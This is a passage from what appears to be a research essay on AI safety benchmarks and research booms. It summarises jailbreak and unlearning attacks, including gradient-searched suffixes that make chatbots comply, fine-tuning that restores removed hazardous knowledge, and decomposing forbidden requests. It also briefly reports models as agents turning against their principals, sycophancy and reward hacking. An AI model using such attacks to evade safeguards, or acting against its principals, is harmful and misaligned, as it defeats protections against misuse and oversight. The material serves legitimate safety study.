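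Desai and colleagues' results partly agree with the earlier ones. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability scores than with scores on benchmarks for other safety concerns, but the average difference was only 0.04. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were more distinct from ability tests. Models that refused more of these requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of −0.42 between the two safety scores), so a high refusal score can partly reflect excessive caution. The team repeated its main analyses separately for models from before and after October 2024, and nearly all the findings held in both groups.

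Their strongest criticism is of bias benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say, but a model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

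In another test, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, as in the Adult dataset, and are penalised for unequal predictions across groups. Models with more general knowledge tended to do worse. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned more about real income inequalities and use that in their predictions. This is the long-known conflict between demographic parity and accurate prediction.

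Bias scores also depended more on the design of the test than on the kind of bias it tested. A model's scores for race and gender bias on the same benchmark were much more alike than its scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. The low correlations between bias and ability are therefore poor evidence that researchers have found a separate property called bias.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests of AI agents and found that a test's correlation with general ability can depend on which score is used. One test, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation with MMLU of only 0.16 across 20 models, down from 0.85 across the first nine. The official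 score was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that jailbreak resistance correlated with ability at 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. These figures are uncertain, but they have the opposite sign from those Ren and colleagues found in 2024. Models of similar ability from different developers also differed considerably in safety, which suggests that developers' choices still matter.

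Other recent results are mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general ability, but for only nine models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general ability was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. That adjustment removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues set out to measure, so the near-zero correlation doesn't contradict their result.

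Desai and colleagues did not include MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, so their study doesn't retest the main result for preference alignment. But other researchers now treat Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena) as an ability test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether agents choose dangerous tools under pressure, uses the site's ratings as its measure of general capability. Models that people rated higher were hardly more likely to behave safely, with a correlation of only about 0.10.

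A benchmark can separate safety from ability, as *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did for honesty. Earlier tests of truthfulness mostly checked whether a model knew the facts, so more knowledgeable models looked more honest. The researchers gave each model a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believed. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy but −59.9% with honesty.

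### The verdict on alignment theory

Ren, Basart and colleagues also drew a much broader conclusion from their 2024 results. They called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and said measurement should replace it. In their LessWrong summary, they limited this criticism to chains of abstract argument about how neural networks will behave. They still credited theorists with useful ideas such as corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

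The researchers' evidence is that plausible arguments often failed to predict the correlations. Some people argue, for example, that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks, so greater ability will solve adversarial robustness. Others argue that attackers will improve as fast as defenders. The first argument fits the ANLI results and the second fits the jailbreak results, but neither explains why the two differ. This is an illustration, not a test of the theory, because one of the researchers wrote the arguments on both sides, under headings that called them "dubious", and the paper doesn't compare predictions theorists made in advance.

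Defenders of alignment research distinguish what a system can do from how reliably people can direct it towards a chosen goal. They argue that a very capable system could keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. Defenders can fully accept this reply and still worry about wrong goals, because it only counts against using MT-Bench to measure alignment.

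Others think there is no real distinction between alignment and capabilities research. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in a passage that appears in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, argues that "alignment research is simply capabilities research" and consists of fixing particular bugs. The preference benchmarks fit that description quite well. But if it were true in general, more capable models should have become less sycophantic and more honest under pressure, and in these studies they did not.

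## People, money and methods that passed into risk-focused work

A boom can help people who study severe risks even if its benchmarks measured the wrong thing. A student who learned to attack image classifiers might later test whether a chatbot has really lost its knowledge of biological weapons. At ten large conferences, only 28 safety papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risks, so any large benefit from the booms probably came through people and methods. Co-author records, careers, grants and the origins of methods now in use give some idea of how much carried over into work on severe risks.

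### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They studied collaboration among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

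Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. They found 83.1% overall, 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher because a link between the camps counts against each camp separately, but only once in the total. The percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the camps, so about 491 of every 591 links, or 83%, are within a camp.

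To check whether chance could explain the division, they ran two tests, each a thousand times. In the first, they kept every link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. With two camps of similar size, about half of the links would fall within a camp. In the second, they kept the number of links each person had but randomised who was linked to whom. The real network was clearly more divided than the random ones in both tests.

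However, part of the division comes from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the keywords in their papers. If two people write two papers on jailbreaks together, both are labelled as safety researchers because of those papers, and the link between them counts as a link within safety. Randomly reassigning the labels doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together.

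The labels are also crude, since just over half of the 4,564 researchers had used both safety and ethics keywords and so counted as mixed. Someone with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords, because the shared paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The links between the camps must therefore involve people with mixed records, and the 83.1% depends on how the calculation assigned those people to a camp.

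Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two camps. They found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Most short chains run through well-connected people in many networks, so the result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

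Co-authorship distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide, although the labelling problem affects them too. Chains of at most five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 93 experts, where technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two camps together, so the wider field may be more divided than the sample.

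Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments keep the camps apart. Many ethics researchers believe that worry about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Many engineers find demands for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a model. This complaint is odd given how many precise formulas fairness researchers produced, but it fits the part of the field that turned away from formulas after the impossibility theorems.

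The study can't show how much the adversarial-examples boom helped risk-focused work, because it counts robustness and alignment as safety research, along with existential risk. It measures only how far ethics research, including fairness, is from that whole group. Co-authorship is also a very incomplete measure of what one field gives another, since a safety team can adopt a fairness researcher's method without writing a paper with its inventor. Roytburg and Miller accept that their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas.

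They also left out journals, preprints and company reports, where some of the mixing happens. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out 18 open problems, has 38 authors, including the adversarial-attack researcher Javier Rando and alignment researchers such as Stephen Casper. It appeared in a journal, according to ETH Zurich's list of Rando's publications (*Javier Rando Ramirez*), so Roytburg and Miller's data don't include it.

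### Careers that began in robustness

Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the published image defences, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that DeepMind's leadership had made it too hard to publish research on security flaws. He had considered starting a security nonprofit or joining a university, but thought he could have more influence at a company that trains large models, where he could affect their design before release.

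Carlini planned to stay at Anthropic for a year, but he seems to have stayed longer. Willison (2026), in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, mentions reports that Carlini was meeting US Commerce Department officials with the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

Rando took a similar route earlier in his career. His publications in dblp, a database of computer science papers, include a 2022 study of attacks and defences for image models. In 2023 he and Florian Tramèr, who had led the attack on thirteen defences in 2020, wrote about how dishonest raters could poison the human feedback used in RLHF. Rando's *CV* lists a doctorate under Tramèr from 2023 and contract work in OpenAI's red-teaming network from 2024. He now describes himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic.

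In 2023, OpenAI chose Aleksander Mądry to lead its new Preparedness team. His version of adversarial training had held up when most other defences failed. The team's job was to track catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves. That December, he addressed a US Senate forum on catastrophic risk (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024, after less than a year in the post.

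Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has had a more lasting role. OpenAI (2024) announced that he was joining its board and credited him with developing the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. He now chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025).

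Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, joined that committee in 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September. He was working on severe risks before the preference-alignment boom began, so his career doesn't count as a return from it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government.

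Kolter and his colleague Matt Fredrikson also founded Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and sells protection against such attacks. The company announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) that it had raised $40 million and that the safety reports for 11 recent advanced models cited its work. These are the company's own claims in a fundraising announcement, but anyone can check the reports. Kolter lists himself as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and the company names OpenAI, which he helps oversee, among its customers.

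These cases show that some people moved from robustness research to work on severe risks, but not how common the move was. They are easy to find because the people became prominent. To measure the rate, someone would have to find out where everyone who wrote, say, three robustness papers before 2020 works now. Thousands of people contributed to the boom, and many may have gone into ordinary product development or stayed with image classifiers.

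Some people in the alignment community believe that adversarial examples drew machine-learning researchers towards alignment. Javier Rando fits this account quite well. He writes on his Future of Life Institute page that controlling machines more intelligent than people could be one of the hardest problems of the coming decades.

Others took safety jobs without clearly making severe risks their main concern. Carlini wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he was very unsure. Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns". People can do valuable work on severe risks without being mainly worried about them, but job titles are weak evidence that the boom changed anyone's mind.

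### Grants for robustness research

Money mostly moved from risk-focused donors into the adversarial-examples boom. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported robustness research through its programme on risks from advanced AI. Its website lists six of the grants below. The others appear on the website of Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, and in two Longterm Wiki entries, *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* and *Grant*.

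| Researcher | University | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
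| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The nine grants add up to about $4.2 million, mostly over three years. The true total is higher because the funder had also supported Raghunathan in August 2021. In most of the descriptions, the research is called "a means to improve AI safety".

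Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation for the smallest grant. It reasoned that research on machine-learning security examines how models behave in the worst case, so it might help ensure that models behave correctly in new situations. It also expected that more funding for such work would move the wider field in a good direction, and described the grant as a small nudge.

Open Philanthropy's $100,000 went to Florian Tramèr, a doctoral student who later became important to safety research. Schmidt Sciences lists him, by then a professor at ETH Zurich, under its AI Safety Science programme (*Florian Tramèr*), and his student Rando joined Anthropic. Mądry and Kolter also went on to safety roles. But Open Philanthropy picked people who were already doing strong work in the field, and Tramèr might have taken the same path without the grant. The grants are therefore better evidence of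 what risk-focused donors hoped to get from robustness research than of what the money achieved.

### Fairness researchers in safety work

Similar moves by fairness researchers are harder to document. In the clearest cases, they gave advice or wrote reports rather than taking full-time jobs on severe risks. The author list of the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a review of AI risks for policymakers, includes Deborah Raji, Hoda Heidari and Arvind Narayanan, all known for work on fairness or auditing. Tramèr is also listed. Roytburg and Miller criticise the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, so the fairness researchers may have had little influence on its priorities.

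At least one leading fairness researcher, Timnit Gebru, went in the opposite direction. She had helped to show that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and she later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. She also argued in *Wired* that effective altruism, a movement behind much of the funding for work on severe risks, was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. Someone who holds that view has good reason not to apply for such funding or join a team that depends on it. The shortage of documented moves may therefore reflect a disagreement about priorities. It may also reflect poor records, since companies publicize new board members more than new auditors.

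### Attack methods

One of the most useful habits safety research took from the adversarial-examples boom is designing attacks for the particular defence being tested. Safety researchers have used a process called unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to produce a biological weapon, from models. If it works, people can't misuse the model for that purpose even after bypassing its refusals. One leading method, RMU, alters the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

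In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Rando, Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the unlearning methods they were testing. One of these was RMU, a safeguard against misuse for mass harm. Training an RMU model on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities, as did removing certain directions from its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Most of the knowledge was still in the model, hidden much as gradient masking hides a classifier's weaknesses. Tramèr had earlier worked on the re-tests of image defences.

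Automated attacks moved into risk-focused work in a similar way. In 2023, Fredrikson, Kolter and two others developed an attack on chatbots that had learned to refuse harmful requests. It used an automated search to find a string of text that, when added to a wide range of requests, made the model much more likely to comply. The search uses gradients to decide which pieces of text to change, so it is closely related to the attacks on images. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes the research as joint work with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Gray Swan now sells automated tests of this general kind.

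Red-teaming by people owes less to the boom in adversarial examples research. Armies and computer security companies used red teams long before that research began. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts for red-teaming in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields from fairness and alignment to chemistry and nuclear risk. A chemist can test GPT-4 by asking it about poisons, without using gradients.

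Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on severe risks, tried to use adversarial training, the boom's main defence. In a 2022 project, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which somebody got hurt. People then searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those too. Mądry and colleagues had used the same cycle of attack and training, but Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked instead of making small changes to a fixed example.

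The project used a harmless task to practise for situations in which one failure could be a disaster, so it needed a filter that would almost never fail, but it didn't produce one. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites the work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

### Planning for models that stay vulnerable

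Safety researchers may have learned as much from the failure of most defences as from any method. Researchers at FAR.AI argued in 2023 that alignment methods should keep working even when the models they use are vulnerable to attack. They distinguished the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which train or check it. The reward model in RLHF is a helper, and if it has weaknesses like those of an image classifier, the main system will tend to learn to exploit them during training, even without a human attacker.

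One hope was that models would become robust as they became more capable. FAR.AI's researchers tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. They trained an opponent to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It still won 76% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for KataGo to play far better than people. A member of the team learned the opponent's strategy and often used it to beat another strong Go program.

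Go was meant to be a hard case, because Go programs train specifically to beat opponents. The result shows that playing far better than people doesn't guarantee robustness, though FAR.AI's researchers acknowledge that a more general system might not have similar weaknesses. They give a 20% chance that somebody solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that somebody solves it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. They would count it as solved if attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe, which is a fairly lenient definition.

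They prefer designs that limit the damage from a successful attack, just as a program with few privileges can do little harm if someone takes control of it. Engineers could stop the main system from sending test queries to a helper that checks it, or use several helpers that work differently, so that at least one might give a warning. If the main system learned to fool a reward model, they could correct the reward model and resume training from an earlier copy of the main system, instead of trying to train the behavior away. Imitating human examples is less risky because it gives the main system little incentive to exploit a helper, but it limits the system to roughly human performance.

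A good objection is that a reward model doesn't need to withstand every possible attack, because it only has to score the main system's current answers, and engineers can keep collecting fresh human choices to correct its mistakes. FAR.AI's researchers accept that this helps as long as people notice and correct the mistakes quickly enough. The objection is therefore fairly strong for an ordinary chatbot and weaker for a system whose work people can't judge.

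Some alignment researchers also doubt that adversarial examples are a close analogy for the problem. An attacker looks for an input that makes a model fail, whereas the main system looks for the highest-scoring answer, which might be a good one. The analogy works better when training is so intense that the highest scores are mostly errors, as in experiments where the reward kept rising after quality began to fall.

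FAR.AI's researchers called robustness a crowded field that had made only modest progress, and thought fault tolerance had received much less attention. Their confidence that vulnerability would be hard to remove depended on the boom, in which thousands of people had spent ten years trying to remove it.

### Documentation and outside tests

Model cards are the best-documented method that passed from fairness research into safety work. Margaret Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues, including Raji and Gebru, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card explains how developers built a model, what they assumed, and how well it works for different groups of people. Results for each group are central because good average accuracy can hide a high error rate for one of them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal,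 which included sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card that it took inspiration from earlier model cards and system cards. A system card covers the rules and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself. The GPT-4 card has a section on stereotypes and unequal treatment, but it also discusses weapons, cyberattacks and whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

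OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), a document in this tradition, also explained a release decision. It came with a scorecard for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's rules allowed the company to release a model only if every risk was rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing it only if every risk was rated high or lower.

The link from fairness research to these documents is therefore clear, though its importance is debatable. OpenAI decided what to test and how much risk to accept, and model cards supplied only a way to publish the results. Companies might have produced similar reports anyway, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Still, outsiders get much of what they know about tests for dangerous capabilities from system cards.

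It is less clear that outside audits passed into risk-focused work from fairness research. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS showed in 2016 what outsiders could learn about a commercial system, and fairness researchers later developed many tools for auditing. ARC, also an outside group, tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could replicate itself and concluded that it probably could not yet. But ARC's founder, Christiano, came from alignment research. ARC's test was also less independent than ProPublica's analysis, since ARC needed OpenAI to give it access to an unreleased model, while ProPublica used public records.

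Raji links fairness research to risk-focused work, having co-authored the model-cards paper and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the resemblance between an audit for racial bias and a test for self-replication doesn't prove that one led to the other, because both also resemble financial audits, which are much older.

### What preference alignment returned

Preference training is more widely used than anything else described here, and safety researchers have built other training methods on it. OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, and reported that the model was much safer in most cases than an earlier version with minimal safeguards. But safety teams had invented the method before the boom began, so an account of this boom should separate what risk-focused researchers contributed to it from what they gained.

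The same problem affects research on the method's failures, because safety teams already knew about reward hacking and sycophancy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reward hacking in 2016. OpenAI warned in a footnote to its GPT-4 document that sycophancy can worsen as models grow. It published that document in March 2023, when the academic boom had barely started.

Academics have since added better evidence, including studies of sycophancy by Shapira, Cheng and their colleagues. Such results matter for severe risks because much oversight of AI systems depends on human approval. If a model learns to say what its raters want to hear, their approval is no longer good evidence that it behaves well. In their study of poisoned feedback, Rando and Tramèr applied attack methods to preference training, so the adversarial-examples boom deserves part of the credit for that work.

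The many variants of DPO probably contributed less, since even a real gain in win rate doesn't obviously bear on deception or loss of control. But they make preference training cheaper, which helps small safety groups as well as companies.

In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers complained that people had started to treat "alignment" and training with human feedback as the same thing. If they are right, the success of the preference-alignment boom made it easier to overlook the parts of the original problem that human feedback doesn't solve.

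### Which boom gave back the most

The adversarial-examples boom seems to have contributed the most to risk-focused work. It supplied people for important safety roles and attack methods that safety teams now use to test safeguards against mass harm, and its failures gave good reason to plan for vulnerable models. Several of these links depend on a named researcher who worked in both areas. This ranking deserves moderate confidence at best, because donors and companies publicly announced many of the links, making them easy to find. The boom contributed much less relative to its size, with about 16,500 papers leading to at most a few dozen documented links.

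Preference alignment probably comes second. It would come first if RLHF counted as one of its contributions, but safety researchers invented RLHF before the boom began. So far, the boom has mainly produced better knowledge of how preference training goes wrong. It is also only a few years old, and its doctoral students are just starting to take jobs.

Fairness ranks third of the three fields on this evidence, but with low confidence. Model cards clearly passed into risk-focused work, while the evidence that audit methods and researchers did is thin. A systematic study of where fairness researchers went could change the ranking. Fairness researchers mostly set out to prevent discrimination, so help with severe risks is a poor measure of their success.

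## What the earlier booms predict and how the predictions have fared

Several researchers who spent years on adversarial examples have warned that work on language models will repeat their field's mistakes. They made these forecasts between 2023 and 2026, so there is now some evidence about whether they were right. Most of the forecasts concern attacks on language models, but they are also relevant to preference alignment because developers use preference training to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

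### The warnings

Carlini gave the best-known warning in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, at a FAR.AI workshop on 21 July 2024 (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). He told alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem. He said their problem was harder and that they might have less time.

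Stephen Casper's retelling of Carlini's warning in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* is harsher than the original. He quotes Carlini as saying that the nine thousand papers "got nowhere". That overstates it, since the robustness record rose quickly until 2020 and has risen slowly since. But Carlini ended by telling his audience that they could have nothing to show for ten years of work.

He thinks alignment is harder mainly because nobody can write down its goal. For an image classifier, the goal is simply to give an altered picture its original label, and gradient descent can search for failures. But nobody knows a formula that equals one whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and zero otherwise. Even that formula wouldn't be enough, because an automatic search needs a measure that rises gradually as the search gets closer to success. Researchers have found substitutes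 that a computer can optimise, but a model that passes a test based on one may still fail when someone rephrases the request.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker has fewer options. Carlini agreed that it might be a lot easier, but he worried that nobody would know whether a defence had worked.

Carlini also extended his earlier argument for worst-case testing to deception, reasoning that if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't do so by chance either. But a model that an attacker can break may still behave well when nobody attacks it, so he advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

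In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues had already warned that faulty tests of defences would recur with language models. In their 2025 paper, Schwinn and colleagues blamed much of the past decade's slow progress on researchers pursuing better scores without rigorous common tests. They asked researchers to divide the problem into simpler parts that others can measure and reproduce. They also expected outsiders to re-test language model defences less often than those for image classifiers. They promised a retrospective, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

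Rando and colleagues made the broadest case in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026). They examined six research areas and argued that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Unlearning, for example, has become a harder problem to define. Researchers originally wanted to remove the influence of a single training record, so that the model would match one trained without it, and they found exact solutions. With language models, they want to remove a whole topic, such as biological weapons, without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Nobody can list every document that contributed to the model's knowledge of such a topic, and training a second model without those documents would cost too much.

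Successful jailbreaks are also hard to define. If any input that leads to harmful text counts, then so does asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence, which reveals no new weakness. Defending against jailbreaks is harder because researchers can't search all possible requests, and skilled people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Evaluation is less reliable because researchers usually use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

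These warnings are less independent than they look, because Carlini and Tramèr are co-authors of the paper by Rando and colleagues, and Casper is a co-author of the 2025 paper by Schwinn and colleagues. Battista Biggio, who comes from the older security tradition, is more independent. In October 2025 he told a security conference that his field had made only small progress in over twenty years, and that security for language models was ill-defined and harder to evaluate. But he has also spent his career studying attacks, which may make him slow to notice when defenses improve.

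### Reasons to expect better this time

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy problems. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues complained that the limit on how much an attacker could change an image's pixels did not match any real attacker. That complaint does not apply to public chatbots, because strangers do type requests into them.

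Rando and colleagues accept that a real danger is worth demonstrating even if nobody can define it precisely. But they want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a danger or to advance science, and for science they prefer narrow, formal problems. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope for the broader ones. One such problem might allow an attacker to change only a few words of a request. That would give academics a score to improve, but it would revive the 2018 complaint, since a real attacker would ignore the limit.

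Another view is that refusing harmful requests is easier than classifying images, because a classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless.

The best evidence for optimism is that newer models have become harder to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But for requests about biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*,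 describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

The trend seems to have continued. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting in July, reports that the nonprofit's testers now rarely get past all the safeguards on leading closed models. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI told the meeting that the remaining work for these models is mostly good engineering and wide adoption, not scientific breakthroughs.

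Rando and colleagues answer that developers may have improved average behaviour while barely improving the worst case. They are right that nobody has a guarantee against the worst case. But requiring several hours of expert work instead of a few minutes will stop some people who would otherwise have succeeded. AISI's result is hard to reconcile with the claim of no progress at all, even though its 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models and one kind of misuse.

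Developers' money and effort seem to explain the improvement better than models' general ability does. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes resistance to developers' investment. Greater ability hasn't made agents consistent either. At the Seoul meeting, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton said that accuracy on his benchmarks had climbed across recent generations while reliability stayed almost flat. Rewording a request could still make an agent fail, a weakness familiar from research on adversarial examples.

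Models with public weights have not gained the same protection. According to Pelrine, anyone can take about fifteen minutes to find a copy of such a model with its refusals removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, described a partial remedy: removing dangerous material from the training data. Restoring the missing knowledge took more than ten times as much effort as undoing any other safeguard. She thinks this works only for self-contained subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

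Some companies hope that several imperfect safeguards will be enough together. Suppose four safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through, but if an attacker already knows how to pass three of them, one in ten does. FAR.AI's testers often find something close to the second case, where every layer fails except one. A new technique against that layer would defeat the whole system.

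The last layer may hold for a long time. Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still claimed to know of no universal jailbreak for its own Claude Mythos model, though a potential narrow one had prompted a response from the US government. Rando and colleagues add that complicated, secret defences make independent tests harder, so outsiders have trouble telling a strong system from one that is just hard to inspect.

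Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF and now at Anthropic, makes an optimistic case that goes beyond jailbreaks. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes a test in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better on this test than those from May. A modest amount of extra training also essentially eliminated one failure, in which models acting as agents turn against the people they work for.

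Leike calls the test very imperfect, but the best available. He also says that people can still read and understand what today's models do, which makes the work easier than it will be with superhuman models. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. So Leike, Carlini and Rando, who all work at Anthropic, expect progress where people can measure the result. They disagree mainly about how much of the problem that covers.

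### Five predictions and how they stand

The earlier booms suggest five predictions about preference alignment and related work on language models:

| Prediction | What would count against it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers keep coming after progress slows | Output falls soon after a plateau | Plausible, but no yearly count exists |
| Reported gains shrink under re-test | Most gains survive tests by outsiders | Mostly right, with one large exception |
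| The word "safety" outlives the motive | Papers that use the word still aim to prevent severe harm | The word has spread further than the motive |
| Evaluation habits and people carry over more than solutions | Older training methods become standard safeguards | Mixed |
| Researchers leave when an easier objective appears | Preference research keeps its share of papers | Training has changed, but nobody has counted researchers |

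**Papers.** Waseda University's classifier was still finding more than 200 papers a month on adversarial examples in August 2026. But the pattern comes from that boom, so the boom's continuation can't test whether the pattern applies elsewhere. It is too early to tell whether it applies to preference alignment. Researchers had shown by 2025 that many variants of DPO perform about equally well, yet new methods and software for preference training continued to appear in 2026. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) describes an explosion of interest in alignment more generally since ChatGPT and reports more than 300 registrations, the most for any workshop in the series.

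The clearest recent example of a re-test is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which a group led by Schwinn audited the judges that Rando and colleagues had criticised. The group put harmful requests to four open-weight models in five ways, from plain questions to automated attacks. People then labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss.

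Some attacks had looked strong because they gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that produces a thousand harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One of the tested attacks produced up to ten thousand answers per request, and at that number a false success is almost certain.

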